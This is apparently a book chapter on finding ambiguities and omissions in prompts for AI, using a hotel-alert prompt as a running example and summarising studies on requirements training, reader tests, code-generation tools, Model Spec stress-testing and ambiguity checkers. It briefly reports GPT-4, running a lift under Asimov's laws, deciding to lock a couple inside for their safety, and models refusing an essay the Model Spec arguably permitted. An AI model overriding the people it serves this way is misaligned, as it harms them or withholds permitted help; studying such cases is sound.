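In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training helps. They randomly assigned 30 people with little experience of writing complex prompts to one of two 40-minute courses. Before and after the course, participants wrote prompts to reproduce a simple game, such as noughts and crosses, and a chatbot, such as a travel adviser. Participants could play the game and read sample conversations with the chatbot.

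The researchers had a list of requirements for each program. A participant's score was the average of the percentage of these requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of desired features that worked when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

The control group watched a 20-minute video about prompting techniques and then practised with ChatGPT. The other group practised only stating requirements, for the game Tetris and for a program that proofreads e-mails. A chatbot tutor compared their requirements with the researchers' list and hinted at what was missing or wrong. For Tetris, the software also carried out the sixth step of literal reading by building faulty games based on deliberate misreadings of vague requirements. Someone who wrote "Use keys to move pieces" might see a game in which the pieces could move upwards.

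Scores rose from 21.9% to 40.9% in the group that practised stating requirements, but by only 0.7 points in the control group. When Ma and colleagues ran the same prompts on a newer model, o3-mini, the trained group gained 23 points and the control group gained 2, so the training helped more with the better model.

The training also changed how people revised their prompts. After seeing what ChatGPT did with their chatbot prompt, eight of the 15 trained participants made a meaningful change to its requirements. Only two in the control group did, while the other 13 left the prompt alone or adjusted the wording and grammar.

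Nearly all the improvement was in omissions. Trained participants left out an average of 5.6 requirements before the course and 3.2 after it. Their average number of incorrect, inconsistent or ambiguous requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. This doesn't show that they became careless, because people who write down more requirements have more chances to word one badly. But the course clearly didn't teach them to notice when a requirement could be read in more than one way.

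Ma and colleagues also found that omitted requirements did more damage than badly stated ones. The number of omissions had a correlation of −0.49 with the quality of the result, compared with 0.05 for the number of badly stated requirements. They infer that models can often correct an inaccurate requirement but struggle to supply a missing one. The second correlation is weak evidence, though, because there were so few badly stated requirements that an effect would have been hard to detect.

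Software that rewrites prompts could not replace the training. Prompt Maker, a popular tool, raised the control group's gain to 7.3 points. It could add common requirements, such as announcing a tied game, which many participants had left out because they hadn't thought to try a game that ends in a tie. But it never added the requirement to cross out the winning cells in any of the 51 cases where the author had left it out. It also introduced errors. For four of the five participants who asked for a list marked A, B, C, it changed the request to a numbered list.

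The experiment shows that people can learn to notice more requirements in under an hour, but it is less clear that they can learn to find the gaps in their own intentions. The participants were describing existing programs, so they could look at the screen to see what they had missed, and they had no private meaning to read into their words. Their tutor also had a list of the right answers, which nobody has for the hotel's prompt. The tests closely resembled the practice tasks, which probably favoured the group that trained on requirements. Even so, that group averaged only 41% afterwards, and its best score was 63%.

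### A checklist for one kind of task

An author without a tutor might use a checklist. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) argue in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* that most prompting advice is too general. The advice in guides is to state the conditions that the result must satisfy, but a programmer who wants a function that removes duplicates from a list may not realise that it matters whether the remaining items stay in their original order.

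Richter and colleagues' method, AGOPS, writes a separate checklist for each kind of task. It starts from examples that pair an incomplete request with a correct answer. One model, acting as the author, receives the request, the answer and a draft checklist, and writes a fuller prompt. A second model tries to carry out that prompt. AGOPS then scores the results, revises the checklist and repeats the cycle many times.

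One programming checklist recommends stating whether a function changes the data it receives, whether it preserves the order of items, and whether a range includes its end points. It also recommends adding one to three examples that settle tricky cases. Each item is a question from the fifth or seventh step of literal reading, adapted to programming.

The results for GPT-4.1-mini show the percentage of correct answers:

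| Task | Incomplete request | Rewritten without a checklist | Rewritten with the checklist | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 24.8% | 54.6% | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| School mathematics | 1.1% | 8.9% | 90.6% | 96.4% |
| Medical questions | 87.7% | 74.9% | 90.4% | 98.6% |
| Programming | 33.9% | 49.7% | 87.6% | 77.0% |

Richter and colleagues simulated all of these authors and didn't test the checklists on people. The model that played the author could see the correct answer, which stood in for everything a real author knows but hasn't written down. A real author may misremember a fact, or misunderstand or skip a checklist item. The model was also instructed to include information from the answer only when explicitly asked, which probably lowered its scores without a checklist and made the checklist look more useful.

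Some of the answer may also have leaked into the prompts. A filter rejected prompts that copied too much of the answer word for word, but a paraphrase could get through. With the checklist, the programming prompts did better than the complete descriptions. Richter and colleagues attribute this to gaps in those descriptions. A leaked answer would have the same effect, although they inspected the checklists and found no sign of a leak.

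The results still support the modest conclusion that a list of specific questions can get people to write down information they have but would otherwise leave out. This is compatible with Hinds, whose experts got no benefit from a list of beginners' problems, because those experts still had to estimate how other people would do. A manager who reads "Say what should happen if an item is still open next time" only has to supply a fact about the hotel.

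A model can also use such a checklist to question the author. Richter and colleagues put theirs in a model's system prompt, and after ten rounds of questions and answers the model's success rate on incomplete programming requests had risen by about 33 percentage points. The hotel manager could have that conversation once, while drafting the prompt.

### Assumptions with no words to check

The manager's rewritten prompt still has at least two gaps. One is in "do not repeat it". If the model starts each hourly run with only the prompt and the current list of complaints, it has no record of the alerts it sent an hour ago. The software has to keep that record and pass it to the model. A human assistant would remember, so the manager never thought about memory.

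The other gap is in the summary. The manager added room numbers to rule out the easiest summary, which only counts complaints. But the staff room door is often open, and a guest on the way to breakfast can now read on the screen that the lock in room 12 is broken. The original prompt didn't require this information, so one of the seven steps helped cause the problem.

Neither gap depends on an ambiguous word. The first five steps start from something on the page, such as a pronoun, a plural or a vague term, so they can work even for an author who is sure the text is clear. The last two depend on which shortcuts and unusual cases the author thinks of. An author who has never doubted that the model remembers its alerts won't consider what happens if it doesn't. Literal reading should therefore be much better at finding ambiguities than omissions, which were the more damaging defect in Ma and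 colleagues' experiment.

The model is unlikely to point out the omission either. Ma and colleagues warn that missing requirements can become "unknown unknowns" for models, because a model with a strong default behaviour can proceed without detecting that anything is missing. The manager assumes that only staff read the screen, the model lists the rooms and faults, and the result appears to match the prompt exactly.

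The manager does know about the door, and could immediately answer the question "Who else could see this?" if a checklist for notices and summaries included it. But the manager is unlikely to think of that question alone, so it would have to come from another person or an earlier mishap.

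## What do other readers reveal that the author cannot see?

A housekeeper who read the hotel manager's new prompt might ask about the staff-room door, because she walks past it every morning. A programmer might ask how the model is supposed to remember which alerts it has already sent. They think of different questions than the manager does because they know different things, and neither has to be a better reader.

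The manager could still learn nothing from them by asking "Is this clear?" Doctors have the same problem with patients, who sometimes say they understand when they don't. AHRQ's *Tool* for checking what patients have understood, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives two reasons. Some patients are embarrassed, and others think they do understand. The second reason applies to any reader, as the overconfident listeners in Lau and colleagues' study showed.

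In *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, a doctor remembers asking a man with diabetes to "add" metformin to the drug he was already taking. Three months later the doctor asked if he had any problems with it, and the patient said no. He didn't mention that he had stopped taking the first drug until the doctor named both. He had no problem to report because he was following the instruction as he understood it.

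Inviting questions has the same weakness, because people who have missed a key point may not know what to ask. According to *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirm whether volunteers have understood a study, and most did so by asking whether the volunteers had any questions. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found that in nearly 83% of them nobody confirmed the volunteer's understanding.

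A better check gets the reader to produce something that would come out differently if they had misread the text.

### Ten readers and one sentence

In 1993, the requirements researcher Alan Davis proposed testing a sentence from a specification by asking each of ten people what it means. If they give more than one interpretation, the sentence is probably ambiguous. Berry points out that an eleventh person might always find another reading, but he still thinks the test captures what makes a specification useful, which is being unambiguous for most practical purposes.

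The manager could run the test like this:

1. Write down the intended answer first, so that a reader's answer can't quietly replace it.
2. Give each reader the prompt alone, as the model will receive it, without explaining anything.
3. Have the readers write their answers before they talk to each other.
4. Compare the answers with each other and with the intended one.

*Measuring Requirements Ambiguity* (2014), a chapter from a book by Gause and Weinberg, describes an "ambiguity poll" that asks readers for numbers, which makes their answers easier to compare. About a thousand people had one minute to think up a design for "a transportation device" and then estimate what it would cost to make. Their estimates ranged from $10 to $1.5 billion, a ratio of 150 million to one (the chapter mistakenly gives 1.5 billion to one). When people had to draw a line from a description that fixed its length,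 width and position to within a quarter of a millimetre, the lines barely differed.

In one such poll, fourteen qualified people estimated the cost of a system that a manufacturer wanted for handling catalogue requests. Their estimates ranged from $15,000 to $3 million, which influenced the company president's decision to stop the feasibility study until the requirement was clearer.

Cost estimates can differ widely even when everyone agrees on what to build, so a wide range doesn't prove that the text is unclear. Asking readers for a number that follows directly from the instruction is safer. Suppose two urgent complaints arrive in the same hour. Staff close one before the next run, but the other appears on three hourly lists. How many messages should the duty manager get? Under the hotel's original prompt, a reader could answer one (a single message about both), two (one for each complaint),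 three (one every hour) or four (one for each complaint on each list).

### How many readers are enough?

Suppose a share *p* of all readers would take a second reading that the author didn't intend. The chance that *n* independent readers all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

The arithmetic is the same as for the number of outputs an author must read to find a fault. If one reader in ten takes the second reading, Davis's ten readers have a 65% chance of exposing it, and a 95% chance requires 29 readers.

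| Share who take the second reading | Chance with 3 readers | Chance with 10 readers | Readers needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | 14 |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 299 |

A handful of readers is therefore enough to find the worst ambiguities. De Bruijn and Dekkers needed only three to find 66 in 102 requirements. Rare misreadings will usually survive any test of practical size. It is hard to say how much they matter for a prompt, because *p* is the share of people who take a given reading. A particular model might never take a reading that one person in a hundred takes, or it might take it every time.

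The formula also assumes that readers are independent, which colleagues who sat through the same meetings are not. Ten people from one of Ribeiro's teams would have exposed nothing, because they all shared the same interpretations. Outsiders are better at finding second interpretations, but insiders are better at supplying facts that the author forgot. One housekeeper may be more useful than 29 strangers for supplying a fact such as the open door.

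### Saying it back and acting it out

Many doctors would not have ten people to ask, and they need to know whether this particular patient has understood. They can check with teach-back, which means asking the patient to explain the plan in their own words. One doctor in the expert interviews guessed that only 20% of doctors worldwide use it. Another worried that "Tell me what I just told you" sounds condescending, which isn't a concern when the reader is a model.

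However, readers can restate an instruction correctly without understanding it. Patient Care Online's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients* describes a study in which 70.7% of patients with low literacy could correctly state the instruction "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". Only 34.7% could show how many pills that meant per day, and the most common wrong answer was two. AHRQ therefore recommends asking patients to demonstrate the dose.

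Language models are very good at rephrasing, which makes a restatement that adds nothing more likely. "Only notify the duty manager about urgent complaints" faithfully paraphrases the hotel's original instruction and has the same three readings. The manager will read the paraphrase with the intended meaning in mind, so will probably approve it. A restatement is useful only if it is more specific than the original. For example, the manager could ask who gets which message, and at what time, on a night with a gas leak and a dripping tap.

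Having somebody carry out the instruction reveals even more. The manager could give two colleagues the prompt, one with the ten o'clock list of complaints and the other with the eleven o'clock list, and ask each to write the summary and any alerts. If the gas leak is on both lists, the second colleague will either send another alert or ask whether somebody has already sent one. Either response shows the manager that the model won't remember the first alert. The test finds this gap only because each colleague, like the model on each run, sees a single list. A colleague who handled both lists would remember the first alert and avoid the problem without noticing it.

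### Cases that the author accepts or rejects

Even when somebody else acts on a prompt, the author has to decide which cases to try, though software can suggest them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could keep one copy of the 2 and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. No automatic check can establish which result the user meant, because only the user knows. Lahiri concludes that a tool should get as much information as possible from each question it asks the user.

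A system called TiCoder chooses its questions in this way. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the procedure:

1. The programmer describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each of which pairs an input with an expected output.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program. If *a* programs pass a test and *b* fail it, the test scores min(*a*, *b*)/max(*a*, *b*), which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the programs agree.
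4. The programmer sees the test with the highest score and answers that it is right, wrong or undefined, meaning that the function has no proper answer for that input.
5. TiCoder discards the programs that contradict the answer and moves on to the next test.

An even split removes half of the programs whatever the programmer answers, so four perfect questions would reduce sixteen candidates to one.

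Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers three tasks. In each, participants had to find the correct program among five suggestions or say that there wasn't one. They succeeded 40% of the time when they only saw the suggestions. When they first accepted or rejected two tests, they succeeded 84% of the time and reported less mental effort. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, an improvement that could be due to chance in such a small study.

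One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the answer 0 accepted it, but when the answer was hidden, half of the participants wrote 3. It is easier to recognise a correct answer than to produce one. People may also accept proposed answers too readily. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some would have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it, though on another task everyone rejected the tool's wrong outputs.

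The participants hadn't written the descriptions, so the study shows that test cases help people understand someone else's request but doesn't measure how well authors find gaps in their own. For authors, a test case has an advantage over a paraphrase because it states an outcome. The manager who reads "Guest in room 9 reports a broken lock at 2 a.m.: no alert" can object to the result without noticing anything odd about the wording that led to it. If someone answers wrongly, TiCoder throws away every correct program, so people should be free to skip a case they aren't sure about.

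Testing a specification against deliberately wrong results can expose omissions. Lahiri describes a formal specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element in the result to appear in both lists and allowed no duplicates. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong, but an empty result always satisfies it. Lahiri and colleagues detected the fault by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them.

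The hotel manager could do this by hand by showing a colleague a summary that contains a guest's name and asking which sentence of the prompt it breaks. With the original prompt, the colleague would find none. This only works for mistakes the manager has already thought of, so asking the colleague to write the worst summary that obeys every sentence is even better.

### When ten samples count as one reader

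Running the prompt ten times on one model can seem like an easy way to get all ten of Davis's readers. Several tools for programmers rely on such repeated runs. They treat a request as unclear if the model's programs behave differently from each other, and as understood if the programs all behave alike.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that it is often a mistake to treat agreement among generated programs as a sign that a specification is complete. One task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models' programs returned the largest number, whole or decimal, every time. The task's author had wanted the largest whole number, but no one could have learned that from ten matching programs.

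One study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on 378 small programming tasks and on versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote ten programs per task. The study treated two programs as the same reading of a task if they gave the same output for every test input. In 50% to 73% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the type of alteration, all ten programs gave the same outputs. Sometimes all ten were correct, but in 23% to 55% of the altered tasks they agreed and were wrong, compared with about a tenth of the original tasks.

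The detection formula therefore overestimates the chance of exposing an unintended reading when the readers are samples from one model. Suppose that all samples agree on a single reading for 60% of ambiguous instructions, and that this reading is unintended in a tenth of those cases. For the other 40%, suppose that each sample independently has a one in ten chance of taking the unintended reading. Ten samples then expose it with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.32, about half the figure for ten independent readers. More samples can't raise this probability above 0.46.

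Using the same formula, Richter and Papadakis calculate that it takes about 300 samples to be 95% confident that the model has less than a 1% chance of producing another reading. Taking that many for each of the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391, and they consider this prohibitive for thousands of functions. But it is only about a dollar per task, which an author could easily spend on an important prompt. The guarantee covers only the readings this model produces, not those of other models or people.

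Some of the shared errors were probably programming mistakes, not misreadings. On a set of much harder problems, the models agreed on a wrong program in 18% to 32% of the original tasks, and making the descriptions vaguer hardly changed those rates. Unanimous samples offer an author no reassurance, whether the shared error is a programming mistake or a misreading.

Clarifying questions have the same problem if they come from comparing samples. Richter and Papadakis simulated a user who knew the intended program and answered questions about the points on which GPT-4.1-mini's programs differed. The success rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still below the 75.8% reached with the original descriptions. For 23% of the tasks, the model's programs were wrong in the same way from the start, so the user was never asked a question. In other cases, the questions were about details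 on which two wrong programs happened to differ. Each conversation ended when all the programs agreed, so in every remaining failure they agreed on a wrong answer.

TiCoder has this limitation too. According to *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), it returns only programs that the model generated at the start. If those programs all interpret the request the same way, every test scores 0, and the scores give the tool no basis for asking about the interpretation the user intended.

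Models seldom ask about an ambiguity unprompted, so an author should request rival readings explicitly. The manager could write: "For each instruction, describe a second reading a careful person might take, and list complaints for which the two readings lead to different actions." The model then has to look for alternatives, whereas repeated sampling only shows which readings it tends to choose. Some alternatives will be far-fetched, but the manager can dismiss those quickly because each comes with a concrete case.

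### Twelve models and 300,000 difficult requests

Different models are usually more independent of each other than samples from one model are. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used twelve models to look for faults in OpenAI's Model Spec.

The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. The models also wrote slanted versions, in which the user already leans towards one of the two values. This produced more than 410,000 requests, and the researchers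 identified 300,000 that differed enough from each other.

Five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 answered the requests. For each value in a request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (an answer that strongly opposes the value) to 6 (one that strongly favours it), and the researchers used these scales to score the answers automatically. They calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and used the larger figure as the measure of disagreement. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

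To find out whether disagreement pointed to faults in the Model Spec, Zhang and colleagues focused on the five models that OpenAI had trained to follow it. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the whole document and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied with it.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one OpenAI model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
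| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most. If the document is clear, at least one of five models should give an acceptable answer, even when their answers differ widely. If all five fail, the document may not allow any acceptable answer. All five failed nearly five times as often when the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as in the random sample. The rate rose from 0.7% for requests with the least disagreement to 9.7% for those with the most.

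Zhang and colleagues then read individual cases and found real contradictions. For example, the Model Spec told models to assume users have good intentions, but it also restricted dangerous information. When a request could serve legitimate research or an attack, the judges could fault a model whether it refused or helped.

The correlation is weaker evidence than the cases. A difficult request can lead models to disagree and answer badly even if the document is clear. And where disagreement was greatest, at least one model still gave an acceptable answer to nine requests in ten. Disagreement is a good guide to which passages an author should reread, but somebody has to read them to judge whether they are unclear.

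The judges test the wording more directly, because they had the document and assessed the same answers. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of 5,000 answers, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. The judge o3 accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations, not from carelessness. As the author, OpenAI could settle this one by stating whether an omission that the user requests counts as an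 inaccuracy.

### Rules for AI as statutes

Courts have long dealt with readers who interpret the same rule differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows two of the legal system's remedies. It starts with a conversation in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. When told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 decided to lock a couple inside the lift for their own safety.

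He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. Five open models judged, one rule at a time, whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%.

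They measured disagreement by entropy. If *P(y)* is the share of judges who reach verdict *y*, then

*H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)*.

With two possible verdicts, the entropy is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

The first legal remedy is to tell every judge how to interpret rules. He and colleagues wrote twelve such instructions, such as to read a rule narrowly, or to read it broadly in light of its purpose. Giving all five models the same instruction usually reduced disagreement, although which instruction worked best depended on the rule. Without one, all five tended to read rules broadly, some more than others. A prompt's author can also add an instruction like this, such as "If a complaint doesn't clearly fit the definition of urgent, treat it as urgent."

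The second remedy is to amend the rule. He and colleagues had a single model judge each conversation twelve times, once under each instruction. Varying the instruction helps avoid the sameness of repeated samples, because each instruction pushes the model towards a different reading. A second model then proposed new wordings of the rule, and the researchers looked for those that produced the least disagreement. When "minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033.

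Another rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version only forbids answers that "promote or condone" them, and its entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a strict reader could say that a cake recipe breaks the old rule because it doesn't oppose torture, while it obviously complies with the new one. Readers may agree about the new wording largely because it requires less. He et al. acknowledge that more consistent judgments don't necessarily match what the rule's author intended.

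An author who edits a sentence until everyone agrees on it therefore needs a record of the original intention to compare it with. Courts can consult the debates and reports that accompanied a law, but He and colleagues note that AI constitutions have nothing comparable. The cases an author accepted and rejected while testing a prompt could serve as that record, since they remain valid however the wording changes.

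### Disagreement without a defect, and defects without disagreement

Readers can disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the text. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Seven of the twelve models came from companies other than OpenAI, so their disagreements are weak evidence about OpenAI's document. Consistent with this, disagreement among OpenAI's five models was a better sign of problems than disagreement among all twelve.

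The form of the question can also create disagreement. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values they put first. When the models could also answer that the values were equal or that it depended, they did so in 48% to 100% of cases across models. A forced choice would have made these answers look like firm opinions. Someone who tests a prompt should let readers answer "The text doesn't settle this", because that is often the most useful answer.

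The author can test whether the wording caused readers to disagree by clarifying the sentence and asking them again. If they now agree, the old wording was probably the cause. If they still differ, they may be disagreeing about what ought to happen, and further rewording will do little good.

Some differences don't need fixing. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges accepted all the answers. Zhang and colleagues think the Model Spec lacks detail here, because some of the answers were clearly more helpful. An author who would be happy with any of the answers could reasonably leave the choice open.

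Agreement among readers can also mislead. All of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues judge that this broke the Model Spec's rule about presenting views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Their judgement is debatable, since the Model Spec also asked for factual accuracy, but looking only for disagreement among the models would have missed the conflict between the two principles. The engineers who all took "stayed above 100 metres" to mean the minimum water level would also have passed Davis's test.

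Readers can agree on the correct reading of a bad instruction. Ten people who read the hotel's new prompt would all correctly interpret it to mean that the summary should mention the broken lock in room 12. But the housekeeper is more likely to object if the manager shows her the finished summary on the staff-room screen, with the door open, than if she sees only the prompt.

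## What does an automatic check find in one's own instructions?

The hotel manager can't call the housekeeper over every time a line of the prompt changes, but software can check each draft in seconds. A checker's performance is measured by recall, the share of real defects it finds, and precision, the share of its warnings that are real. A checker that flagged every word would have perfect recall but very low precision.

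### Searching for risky words

The simplest checkers compare a text with a list of words that often cause trouble. In *Avoiding Ambiguity in Requirements Specifications*, Tjong (2008) built one called SREE, which has ten lists. They include quantifiers such as "all" and "any", pronouns such as "this" and "they", weak verbs such as "could", and a long list of vague expressions that also contains "only" and "unless". The longest list has 11,287 plural nouns. SREE shows each match with the sentences around it, and the user decides whether the ambiguity is real.

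Tjong chose this design because checkers that analyse grammar have a recall of about 80%. Nobody knows which fifth they missed, so someone still has to search the whole document. SREE finds every "only", so a person who has reviewed its warnings can stop checking for that word and look for other problems.

But SREE finds only what is on its lists. Tjong tested it on a specification for a new airport in Adelaide and another for an electronic switching system. It missed 21 ambiguities in the first and 42 in the second, including "world-class" and "predetermined". Tjong had used both documents to work out the rules behind the lists, so SREE would probably miss more in an unfamiliar text.

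Tjong reports a precision of 67.78% for the airport and 65.84% for the switching system. Both figures are slightly too high because the totals count missed ambiguities as if SREE had flagged them. Excluding the missed ones, SREE gave 681 warnings about the switching system, or one for every seven words, and 434 (64%) were real. Plurals caused 195 of the 247 false warnings. Dropping the list of plurals would have raised precision to 88%, but SREE would have missed another 70 real ambiguities.

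These figures depend heavily on who decides which warnings are real. Tjong accepted all 48 warnings about words like "all" and "any" in the switching specification, and 70 of the 265 about plurals. By Ribeiro's stricter standard, SREE's precision on such words would be below 1%.

Even a word search takes some care. ARM, a NASA tool, counted 195 instances of "or" in the switching specification, while SREE found 14. ARM may have also matched the letters inside words such as "for".

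In the hotel's three-sentence prompt, SREE would flag "all", "only", "This" and "me", which all deserve attention, along with the harmless "and" in "between midnight and six". It would miss "urgent", which isn't on any of its lists. It also can't detect that the rule about night-time messages conflicts with the alerts, or that the rule about guests' names is missing.

Tjong and Berry (2013) concluded in *The Design of SREE* that the tool does not achieve its goals. They still thought the division of labour was promising after comparing the time it took with that of a completely manual search.

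### Adding grammar

*Ambiguity Detection*, by Gleich, Creighton and Kof, describes a checker that uses 38 patterns from Berry and colleagues' handbook on ambiguity and from writing guidelines at Siemens. A separate program first labels each word's part of speech, which lets the checker find passive verbs and flag every adjective and adverb. The checker also explains each warning so that users can learn from it.

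Gleich and colleagues tested an automatic ambiguity check on about 100 sentences from real requirements documents, half in English and half in German. Eleven people, a mix of engineers, students and researchers with no training in ambiguity, marked the problems they saw. A passage counted as a defect if at least one of them marked it.

The paper's main claim is that the tool finds four times as many genuine ambiguities as an average analyst. But each person found 19% of the defects on average, while the tool found 55% in English and 53% in German, nearly three times as many. The tool's precision was 47% in English and 34% in German.

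The "four times" claim seems to rest on a recall of 86%, which Gleich and colleagues calculated after revising the set of defects. They removed markings that contradicted the guidelines and added defects under the guidelines that all eleven people had missed. Precision then rose to 95% in English and 97% in German. But the tool's patterns come from the same guidelines, so the revised figures mostly show that the tool follows them.

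The original figures may understate the tool's precision, though, because eleven people can all miss a second meaning. But many of the added problems were passive verbs, which did little harm in experiments, so the real precision is probably between the two sets of figures.

One sentence the tool missed was "The system shall allow taking at least 2 pictures per second." A reader asked whether a picture counts as taken when somebody presses the button or when the system stores it. The wording doesn't look suspicious, and only someone who thinks about cameras would ask.

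A full parser goes further and works out every grammatical structure that a sentence could have. Kiyavitskaya, Zeni and colleagues, in *Requirements for Tools for Ambiguity Identification and Measurement*, describe a prototype that turns these structures into a score. It multiplies the number of structures, *δ(S)*, by a penalty *π(S)*, which runs from 1 for a normal sentence to 4 for one that the parser considers badly formed:

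*δ\*(S) = δ(S) × π(S)*.

One automatic check scored sentences from a 17-sentence description of a video rental shop. "Customers select at least one video for rental" had ten structures and a penalty of 4, so it scored 40. Changing "for rental" to "to rent" lowered the score to 10.

The score seems to reflect how hard a sentence is for the parser more than how hard it is for a reader. The highest score was 72, for "Any past-due amount must be paid before new tapes can be rented", which most customers would understand. "The video inventory file is updated" got the lowest possible score, 1, although the text never specifies which file this is or who updates it. Kiyavitskaya and colleagues found those gaps by reading the text themselves. They didn't measure the prototype's recall or precision.

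### Using a language model as the checker

A language model's internal activity may reflect an ambiguity that its answer doesn't mention, so some researchers measure that activity instead. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) tests this with three small open models from Meta, Mistral and Google. The researchers record the activity of the artificial neurons in one layer while a model processes a question, then average it over the whole question to get a list of numbers, *h*. They train a simple classifier to calculate *w·h + b*, where *w* contains a weight for each neuron and *b* is a constant. A high result means the question is probably ambiguous, and a few neurons provide much of the signal.

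This method isn't yet very useful for checking a prompt. The average gives one result for the whole question, so it can't show which phrase is ambiguous. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which customers of commercial models don't have. And the tests used questions, so they don't establish its recall or precision for instructions.

The AI companies' own tools work by giving a model a prompt to review. OpenAI's *Optimize Prompts* includes the full instructions for an early version of the company's prompt optimizer. That version has three checkers, all running on GPT-4.1. One looks for contradictions, one for missing details of the output format, and one for examples that break the prompt's rules. Two other components then rewrite the prompt and the examples.

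The contradiction checker compares every instruction with all the others, which is tedious for a person to do with a long prompt. It would probably find the conflict between the hotel's alerts and its rule about night-time messages. But none of the three checkers is designed to look for second readings, vague terms or missing requirements, apart from those about format, so the hotel's "only", "urgent" and guests' names fall outside their scope.

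OpenAI takes the opposite approach to SREE. It discourages its checkers from reporting uncertain problems, and it tells the one that reviews examples that "uncertain or ambiguous cases are not issues". Each checker reports at most five problems. The author gets fewer false warnings, but the checkers will miss more real defects.

OpenAI tested the system on 20 hand-labelled prompts, and it was right about all of them. But the company had used the same prompts to adjust the instructions and choose the model. Even with new prompts, 20 correct results would not be strong evidence, because a checker that is wrong 14% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting all 20 right (0.86²⁰).

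| Checker | Test text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREE | Short test text | 87% | 83% |
| SREE | Airport specification | 83% | 64% |
| SREE | Switching specification | 91% | 64% |
| Gleich and colleagues, original defects | About 50 English sentences | 55% | 47% |
| Gleich and colleagues, original defects | About 50 German sentences | 53% | 34% |
| Gleich and colleagues, revised defects | The same 100 sentences | 86% | 95–97% |
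| OpenAI's three checkers | 20 prompts also used for tuning | 100% | 100% |

In the table, SREE's warnings exclude the ambiguities it missed, but its recall figure includes them as misses. Readers can't use the table to rank the tools, because each test used a different definition of a defect.

### Tools that rewrite the prompt

When OpenAI's system finds a contradiction, it keeps the instruction it judges closer to the author's intention and removes or merges the other. One of the 20 test prompts contains an English sentence requiring answers in English and a Spanish sentence forbidding them. The user then asks the time in Spanish. The solution OpenAI's staff wrote keeps English, but an author who added a line in Spanish could well have wanted Spanish. The system is right to report the contradiction, but it can only guess which language the author wanted because the prompt doesn't make that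 clear.

The hotel manager could lose the night-time alerts this way. A rewritten prompt could be clear and consistently produce no messages between midnight and six, but a gas leak would then go unreported until morning.

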